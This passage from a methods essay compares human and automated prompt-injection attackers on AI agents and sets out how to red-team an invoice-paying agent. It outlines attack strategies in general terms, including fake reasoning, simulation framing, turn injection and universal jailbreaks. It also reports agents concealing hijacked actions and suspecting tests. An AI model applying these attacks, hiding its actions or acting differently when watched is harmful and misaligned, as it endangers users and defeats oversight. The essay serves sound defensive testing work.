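That conclusion is sound, but the two percentages exaggerate the gap between a person and a program, because the 100% is the combined result of a group. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The program's 69% is 20 scenarios, so the best participant was ahead by about two, which could easily be chance.

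The crowd also made many more separate attempts than the program, which ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues say that the program's results vary a lot between runs. If each new run had a 20% chance of succeeding in any of the nine scenarios it missed, ten more runs on each would be expected to break about eight of them. The real chance could be much lower, but a fairer comparison with the crowd would still give the program more than one run per scenario.

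The comparison by number of queries has the same problem. People collectively needed fewer queries than the program, but a scenario counted as broken at a given budget if any participant broke it within that many queries. If 300 people each have a budget of 50 queries, they can make 15,000 queries in total.

Some of the contest rules put human attackers at a disadvantage. The contest gave higher scores and a $200 prize for short injections, so participants had a reason to spend attempts shortening attacks that already worked. Effort also varied between scenarios, and many participants had little experience, so the average participant would be a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

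Comparing human attackers with automated ones is most useful for hard targets. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without added defences, the program succeeded on all of its AgentDojo test cases, with a median of 13 queries, so people can't improve on its success rate. Against GPT-5 mini, also without added defences, it succeeded on 75%, with a median of 58 queries in the successful cases. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise that success rate.

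### Two large contests on agents

Two public contests on the Gray Swan Arena website provide far more data about human attackers, but neither tested an automated attacker under the same rules.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 of those attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Participants found successful attacks on every model for every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in chat.

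The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single attack per behaviour succeeded for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attacks per behaviour succeeded for nearly all of them on most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026 had stricter rules. A successful attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, and 8,648 of these attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 of the contest's 41 scenarios. Opus failed at least once in 13 of the 37, and Gemini in all of them.

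The conditions favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation before the injection point and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked providers to turn off any filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

The contest's 0.5% success rate and TAP's rate in Hofer and colleagues' test, where it hijacked GPT-5 in about 4.5% of runs, count attempts differently, so the gap doesn't show that people did worse than TAP. The contest's rate includes every failed try on the way to a success, while TAP's covers only the finished injections and leaves out the candidates the search tried first. Counted the contest's way, a TAP search that succeeded on its 105th and last candidate would have a success rate of about 1%.

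Even within the contest, the success rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and did so about four times per submission. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

### Reusing what works

Participants sometimes reused an attack with small changes. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all submitted by one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the situation as a simulation and made the injected text look like its control panel.

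That person had, in effect, written a universal attack by hand. The success rate per attempt therefore counts both new attacks and reused ones. Cumulative successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked widely. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results.

An attack's general strategy doesn't predict its success very well. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, inserting text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, worked in 4.3% of attempts, compared with about 3.2% overall. Much of the attacker's skill is probably in fitting the strategy to the situation.

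### Which human attacks transfer

Both contests tested whether attacks found on one model also work on others. In the 2025 contest, the full table of source and target models showed that attacks which broke robust models also broke many weaker ones, that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, and that some models were vulnerable to almost any attack that had worked on another model.

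Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they replayed 2,679 successful attacks.

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

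They suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training has to exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. That is plausible, but the high figures in the first row could have other causes. Only 44 of the replayed attacks came from Opus. Opus failed in a minority of scenarios, and those were probably easier to attack on every model. Participants could also reuse a successful attack on another model, so some of the attacks that succeeded against Opus may already have worked on other models. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenarios would remove the effect of easier scenarios.

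The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Because they selected only attacks that didn't transfer, the 95 can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. Better evidence comes from the replay results, in which attacks that people wrote against Qwen almost never worked on the two strongest Claude models.

Attacks developed on an easy source model seem to fail on robust targets even when a person writes them. Some of the poor transfer of GCG suffixes may therefore come from using a small open model as the source, not from using gradients. A person can avoid this problem by practising on a robust closed model, which GCG can't do.

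### When automation does better

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), Mulla, Dawson and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Nasr and colleagues. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Many of its 30 challenges involve getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

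The automated attacks here were run by people using scripts. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand. These mixed cases succeeded less often (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%), but both succeeded more often than manual attacks. People who write scripts may be more skilled or determined, which would raise their success rate even if the scripts didn't help. Mulla and colleagues inferred who was using a script, mainly from the number, timing and content of requests, so they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

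They also worry that people automate more on hard challenges, which could distort the comparison. Based on their results for individual challenges, the automated cases would have had an overall success rate of about 48% if they had succeeded at the manual rate on each challenge. That is almost the same as the actual manual rate, so the choice of challenges doesn't explain the 22-point gap. Skill, persistence and the scripts themselves remain possible explanations, but the data can't separate them.

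Per attempt, the result reverses, with manual users needing an estimated 50 or so attempts for each challenge they solved and automated users about 260. Manual sessions averaged 8.0 attempts, which makes about 152,000 in total and leaves about 63,000 for the automated sessions. Mulla and colleagues report a much higher average of 472.5 attempts per automated session, but across 868 sessions, that would make 410,000 attempts, almost twice the size of the whole dataset. If the higher figure were right, automation would look even less efficient.

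In one example, a script failed 613 times to get the contents of a hidden table from a database assistant, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the table's name. Few people would have tried that many times. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game.

The scripts in Crucible date from 2024 and early 2025, and attack models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026, OpenAI reused the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by models. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could query GPT-5.1 first, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained as an attacker, did better still.

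The most surprising result is that GPT-5.5's untested attacks, written without feedback from the target, matched those of people who could retry repeatedly. But the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the people. The contest's collection contains attacks on 13 models, so many were probably written for a model other than GPT-5.1, and even an attack replayed on the same model can fail. GPT-5.5 is also newer than the contest and may have learned from people's published attacks.

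GPT-Red benefited from a very large training run. It also often had access to the target's token probabilities, which an outsider attacking GPT-6 Astra would not have. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, since people may think of kinds of attack that it misses.

One of GPT-Red's discoveries supports this caution. People were already using fake reasoning to attack AI agents before GPT-Red learned to write text that the target mistakes for its own reasoning. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* listed imitation reasoning as a common human strategy in 2025, although OpenAI describes the attack as independently novel when GPT-Red found it. GPT-Red's versions were elaborate, and it could produce many of them.

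Human attacks also go out of date. When OpenAI replayed the contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked, while GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same scenarios. This is weak evidence of what people could do now, because the human attacks were fixed texts written for older models. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6, though OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 to resist it. A fair comparison would need people to write new attacks for GPT-5.6.

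### What an attempt costs

Automated attacks clearly cost less per attempt than human ones. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, or roughly $139 an hour. The table compares this with the prize money in the two contests.

| Human attackers | Payment | Attacks | Successes | Cost per attack | Cost per success |
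|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest | $171,800 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | $0.10 | $2.77 |
| March 2026 contest | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $0.15 | $4.63 |
| Seven experts | $20,000 | 2,894 | 386 | $6.91 | $52 |

The contests look cheap because they paid prizes instead of wages, and many participants must have worked for little or nothing. The experts' row includes only the attacks they submitted, while the contest rows include every try. If the experts made four tries per submission, as the contest participants did, each try cost about $1.70. The targets and the tests for success also differed, so the table can't show which group was more skilled.

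*AutoPI* (2026) compares four automated injection attacks on the same hardware, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B. The attacks used between 0.6 and 14 GPU-seconds per attempt, or 0.05 to 1.2 cents at an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour. PIMiner, from *Agent Against Agent* (2026), was the most expensive to run because its attacker model writes about ten thousand tokens per attempt. One of the other attacks needed about 78 GPU-hours of training, which would cost $234 at the same price, less than the cost of two hours of an expert's time.

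At 1.2 cents per attempt, a program could fail more than 4,000 times for every success and still cost less than the experts did. An attacker who runs an open model privately has little reason to pay people except to find ideas that the program misses.

The cost difference is much smaller when the target is an expensive commercial agent. At the price assumed earlier, a full AutoInject search of 260 attempts would cost about $52, the same as the experts cost per success, and the search might fail. Human attackers also pay for the agent's calls, but they may need fewer. If the provider closes accounts that send suspicious requests, the success rate per attempt matters more than cost.

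In Crucible, people working by hand had the advantage on that measure. It is uncertain whether they still do, since GPT-5.5 could match contest attacks without making any queries. An attacker today could ask a strong model for several cover stories, choose the most convincing one by hand, and use the few available attempts on it. None of these studies measures how well this would work against an agent that allows only a few tries.

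## Designing a red-team test for a restricted agent

Suppose a company has an agent that reads emails from suppliers and pays their invoices. The agent runs on a closed model that returns text and tool calls but no output probabilities. Before deploying the agent, the company wants to red-team it, that is, attack it to find its weaknesses.

A test can easily make such an agent look safer than it is. If a tester tried some published attacks once each and counted the replies that contain a refusal, the agent would probably do well, but the company would learn very little.

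### Goal and access

The tester should first write down the attacker's goal as an action that a program can check, such as a payment to an account that isn't on the company's list of suppliers. It is just as important to specify what the attacker can send to the agent and see in return. An outsider who emails a fake invoice sends the agent one message and sees only whether the money arrives, while an employee who wants to misuse the agent can talk to it for an hour and read every reply.

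Testing for the employee requires whole conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tested 15 closed models and found that single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, while attacks spread over several turns succeeded 24.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%. On Amazon's Nova Micro, single messages succeeded more often (64.9% against 30.9%), so a tester can't infer one rate from the other. Cisco calls these attacks prompt injections, but they resemble jailbreaks because the attacker talks to the model directly.

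For each attacker, the tester should run the test twice. In the first run, the attacker gets only what they would really have. In the second, they also get the system message, the tool definitions, transcripts of failed attempts and many more tries. Attackers can rehearse, system messages leak and attack methods improve, so a good result from the first run may not last. If the agent passes the first run and fails the second, its safety depends on attackers lacking the extra information or the extra tries.

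Results from a generous test only bound what the attackers in that test could do, though researchers often treat them as a general upper bound. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1. The security company Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker, Shade, on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These results are for models with reasoning switched on and no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

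| Model | Older attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Newer attacker: attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

The older test already favored the attacker, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. Even so, an upper bound based on the test's result for Opus 5 would have been too low by a factor of 34.

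### Choosing the attacks

It makes sense to run the quickest attacks first. A tester can replay transferred suffixes and published injections in an afternoon. If any of them work, the agent has a serious problem, since anyone could do the same. The tester learns much less from a pass, because GCG injections from a small open model succeeded less than 2% of the time on the GPT and Claude models in Hofer and colleagues' study.

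None of the 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published from their contest worked on a closed model, so an agent built on one will probably pass a test that consists of replaying them, and the result would be uninformative. The full collection of 2,679 attacks is a much better minimum, and the organisers offer to run it for people who ask.

The next step is to search for attacks with a language model, because this needs only text and tool calls and produces attacks written for the particular agent. The tester should add a trained attacker if one is available. In *AutoPI*'s comparison, CtH, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, compared with 10.4% for the benchmark's own template. With equal computing budgets, CtH reached 84.1% and AutoPI's best untrained strategy reached 68.2%.

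The attackers' budgets have to be equal in computation rather than in number of attempts, because 100 AutoPI attempts can use less computation than 10 PIMiner attempts.

A single technique can be enough to give an attacker a high success rate, so a test that misses the agent's weakest point will overstate its security. *AutoPI* cites an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to turn injection, which fakes the structure of the conversation, it succeeded in 64%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection, but evidently did not use it enough.

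Testers can reduce this risk by working through a list of techniques. One AutoPI mode tries all 132 variants in a catalogue of 34 techniques. Given 529 attempts per scenario on Qwen3.6-35B, this sweep broke 42.9% of scenarios and succeeded with 31 of the techniques. Refining the benchmark's template instead broke 67.0% of scenarios but succeeded with only 20 techniques. A company would choose template refinement to learn how easily its agent breaks, but it also needs the sweep if it wants to fix the agent.

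Human testers should come last because they cost the most, and they should know the system. In the invoice example, someone from the accounts department would know that suppliers sometimes send corrected bank details and that staff rarely question them. An automated attacker might never try exploiting this. People in earlier contests also found weaknesses that search programs missed, although they worked in large groups and had many more chances to find them.

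### Giving human finds to the search

Once a person has found a jailbreak that works, a program can produce variations of it far more cheaply than the person can. The best use of a small budget for human testing is therefore probably to find jailbreaks from which an automated search can start.

*AutoPI*'s results support this when the starting text is good. AgentDojo's human-written template was a strong starting text for the AgentDojo scenarios it was written for. The unchanged template broke none of the 41 scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Refining it on those scenarios broke 12, while the sweep, which doesn't need a starting text, broke 14.

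There is some evidence that expert guidance makes jailbreak searches more successful. The nonprofit FAR.AI built tools that combine more than 60 published jailbreak techniques, and tested four models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that on Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Neither method found any on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

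A tester who only refines attacks that people have already found will mostly produce variants of them. In *AutoPI*, 99% of the successes that came from refining the AgentDojo template kept one of the template's techniques. Part of the budget should therefore go to a search that starts from scratch.

### What counts as a success

An agent can refuse a request and act on it anyway, or agree and do nothing, so the test has to check completed actions. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) applies a strict version of this rule to coding agents. In one task, where the attacker wants a backdoor in a company's code, the attack counts as successful only if the agent writes the backdoor, commits it and pushes it to the internal repository. Each injection ran 50 times, in a new container each time, so that no run could affect the next.

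The reviewers also recorded whether the agent warned the user about the injection in its final reply. This is worth recording, but separately from whether the agent took the harmful action, because a hijacking usually does less damage if the user hears about it straight away. The published rates from Dziemian and colleagues' contest leave out most hijackings that the agent revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in 53% of those, for a published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's published rate is 0.5%, but it hid only 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A company that mainly worries about losing money should use the rate of all harmful actions, hidden or not.

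Agents that stop to ask for confirmation need a separate category, because whether the attack succeeds then depends on the user. For the invoice agent, I would record whether the payment went through, whether the agent asked for approval with the attacker's details already filled in, and whether it warned anyone.

The tester should also check, as AgentDojo does, that the agent can do each malicious task when its user asks it to. *AutoPI* runs this check 50 times per task.

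Finally, a security score means little unless the agent still does its job, since an agent could resist every malicious email by ignoring all email. When OpenAI trained GPT-Red, it rewarded the defending models both for resisting attacks and for finishing their tasks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In *AutoPI*, three defences cut the success rate of replayed injections to between 2.6% and 8.3%, but also lowered the agent's success rate at ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points.

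### Counting repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

But an agent can also average 0.5% if 95 of 100 scenarios never fail and the other 5 fail 10% of the time. A hundred attempts at each scenario will almost certainly break only those five, or about 5% of the total. The two agents have the same average failure rate but need different repairs. The first is slightly weak in every scenario, while the second might become safe if its developer removed one tool. Until then, an attacker who knows which scenarios are weak has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

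Real agents fall between these extremes. The next table shows the success rate per attempt in several tests, and how many scenarios would have been breached if all had been equally vulnerable. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Claude Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's September card.

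| Test, without extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if all scenarios were equal | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, older attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.3% | 200 | nearly 100% | 77.5% |
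| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.6% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

In every case, treating the scenarios as equal overstates the damage, sometimes by more than a factor of two. In the browser test, all 29 successful attempts came from 10 of the 110 scenarios. Reporting only the 0.3% for Sonnet 5 could instead understate the damage, because a reader might not guess that a patient attacker could break more than a sixth of the scenarios.

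A report therefore needs the success rate for each scenario, along with the number of attempts. Both are also needed to judge safeguards. Anthropic's prompt injection probes, which are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, would help a lot against an attacker with one attempt but hardly at all against one with 200. Against the newer attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%, but the number of scenarios broken within 200 attempts only fell from 38 to 36.

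### How sure the numbers are

Chance can strongly affect the results of a small test. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 browser scenarios. The same attacks could still work in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

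Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow. In the browser test without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, which gives an interval of 1.7% to 3.6% by the standard formula. Allowing for clustering within scenarios widens it to about 1.1% to 4.2% if the 10 weak scenarios were equally weak, and further if they weren't. Dziemian and colleagues report an interval of only 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, about what 90,000 independent attempts would give. But their participants often reused an attack, and a few skilled people had a lot of influence, so the real uncertainty must be larger. Adding new scenarios narrows the interval more than adding attempts at the old ones.

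Confidence intervals also show whether a ranking of attackers is meaningful. *AutoPI* reports a success rate 20% to 50% higher than other adaptive attackers achieved against Claude Haiku 5.5, the most robust model in its tests. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, CtH and PIMiner broke 5 each, and the benchmark's fixed template broke 4. The interval for 6 out of 97 runs from about 3% to 13%, so these results don't establish which attacker is best.

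Testers also need to rerun each successful attack several times to see whether it works reliably or succeeded by luck. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed, although the success rate for the Claude and GPT models was at least 50%.

### Testing the system around the model

Users never interact with the model directly, so the test should cover everything around it, including filters, permission checks, rate limits and the provider's account monitoring. Most published tests leave out monitoring, though it is one of the better defences against attackers who need many tries.

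In a hypothetical example, a provider's filter flags one in five failed attempts, and the provider suspends an account after five flags. An attacker therefore gets about 25 attempts per account. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, whatever the scenario, the chance of at least one success falls from 39% with 100 attempts to 12% with 25. Using four accounts raises it back to 39%, so the tester also has to find out how hard it is to open new accounts.

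Account limits don't stop an attacker who spreads attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of being hijacked, the email would hijack five agents on average, and each owner would see only one odd email.

Safeguards can also change which model the tester is attacking. When a classifier in Fable 5.1 detects a risky request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In the coding test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, so the 9.3% success rate in the table mostly reflects attacks on Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous.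 A tester should log which model answered each request.

The agent may suspect that it is being tested. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding by OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, so a test inbox should look like a real one, with years of dull correspondence and plausible names. Where the provider shows the agent's reasoning, reading a sample helps testers spot suspicion, but they will miss any that the agent doesn't write down.

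### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. A new tool gives attackers a new goal, and Lee and colleagues found that a different harness can change a model's success rate by tens of percentage points. In Cisco's study, turning on the reasoning setting in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance while developing GPT-6.2 and adjusted when the models refuse, according to the system card quoted by thezvi. Anthropic taught early versions of Claude Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results, which made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in, according to the system card cited in *AutoPI*. A company that retested only tool results would have seen an improvement and missed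 the new weakness.

Cisco suggests that developers hold back a model for further safety review if retesting shows it has become more than three percentage points worse on the most successful kinds of attack. It also suggests that they review by hand any model whose single-turn and multi-turn results differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models Cisco tested had a larger gap than that.

Rules like these are easy to follow, but the three-point rule needs a large test. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 13% takes about 1,800 independent attempts on each version. Cisco's study had enough single-turn prompts for this, about 2,000 per model, but it had fewer than 100 conversations per model. With 100 conversations and a success rate of 25%, the margin of error is more than eight points either way.

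### What laboratories and public bodies report

Anthropic has published attack rates by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards since at least February 2026, when VentureBeat compared its figures with other companies'. The September card describes how each attack was prepared, and the tests differ greatly.

In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker gets 200 attempts per scenario and has trained on the same scenarios. For coding, however, Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, including Fable 5.1. In the browser test, Anthropic replays attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, ten times per scenario, without searching for new ones. The zero for Fable 5.1 with full safeguards therefore only covers transferred attacks, and an attacker who worked on Fable 5.1 directly might do better.

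Anthropic also reports results from a benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which Gray Swan built from its contests. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. These results also come from replayed attacks. Anthropic notes that its models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection, while the others ran in the form their developers offer to the public.

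**OpenAI** relies heavily on trained attackers. It trained a language model with reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent, and it uses what the attacker finds to fix the agent. A later attacker, GPT-Red, often saw the target's token probabilities too. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with helping to reduce failures on its hardest test of direct injections, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

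TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed directly into the chat. For a company whose agent reads other people's emails, the rate to look for is the success rate of attacks through outside content. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

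Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a wide range of attacks because models trained on handwritten ones may not resist new ones, according to *AutoPI*. For Gemini 4, it rewards its automated attacker for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old ones. It does not publish its list of techniques or say how many of them worked, so outsiders can't check how varied the attacks were. In December 2026, Gray Swan's public tracker listed attack success rates of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, as reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The same list had Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, at 64.7%. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's without the number of attempts behind them.

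Public bodies have mostly worked through Gray Swan's contests. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), co-wrote Dziemian and colleagues' paper. Both bodies receive the full data, including the attacks that worked, but each AI company receives only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones.

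The organisers plan to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and models. They hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of labels, so that people couldn't all target a model with a weak reputation. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. This labelling method is worth copying in any test with human attackers.

Smaller developers have started to use the same services. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Shade, the contest benchmark and a public bug bounty among the outside tests of its first open-weight model. Using the same tests makes results easier to compare, but much of the industry now depends on attacks from one company, Gray Swan, and a technique it overlooks could go untested almost everywhere.

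### Disagreements over test design

People who design these tests disagree about how much help to give the attacker. Anthropic describes its stronger coding attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to match it, since they rarely know the scenario in advance and could be discovered each time they fail. By that reasoning, a company that designs its agent around the 56.9% figure could make it much less useful to stop an attacker it is unlikely to face.

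However, nobody knows what resources real attackers have. One person can train an attack model and share it, giving everyone who receives it a strong starting point. *AutoPI* also argues that when a model resists most ready-made attacks, only an attacker with generous access can reveal its remaining weaknesses.

I think which test result the company relies on should depend on what the agent can do. The realistic result is enough for the invoice agent when the worst outcome is a wrongly sorted email. With payments, one successful attack may cost more than the convenience is worth. If attacks on payments succeed in the generous test, the company should require a person to approve each new account number, whatever the realistic test found.

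Anthropic warns in its card that fixed benchmarks can give "a false sense of security", and Nasr and colleagues' attacks on 12 defences are strong evidence for that. But fixed benchmarks are still useful for comparing versions of an agent. If a new version does worse on exactly the same attacks, the agent has changed, whereas a different result from an adaptive attacker could mean that the attacker improved or was lucky.

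This only works if the set stays fixed. In July 2026, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's September card, the rate for the same model is 4.8%. Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios in the meantime, and the later test also let older models answer some of the requests. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with another model's September figure would mostly measure the change in the benchmark.

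Fixed attack sets can also make comparisons between models unfair. Contest participants write their attacks for the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark made from the results. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. A company testing its own agent can avoid these problems by checking each new version against a private set that never changes, and by basing any claim that the agent is secure on a new adaptive search.

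The main argument against gradient-guided attacks is that a tester gains little from them, since TAP did better than GCG in Hofer and colleagues' study even where GCG had full access. Cost is a weaker objection. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, one GCG search for each of the study's 80 task pairs would take 120 GPU-hours and cost $360, less than three hours of an expert's time at the rate that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues paid.

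For an agent on a closed model, I would replay old suffixes rather than search for new ones. For an agent on an open-weight model, I would include gradient attacks, because any attacker can download the weights and run algorithms like those in *Claudini*. Developers of closed models can also run gradient attacks, since they have the weights. If they publish the results, their customers can learn something about the model that they can't test themselves.
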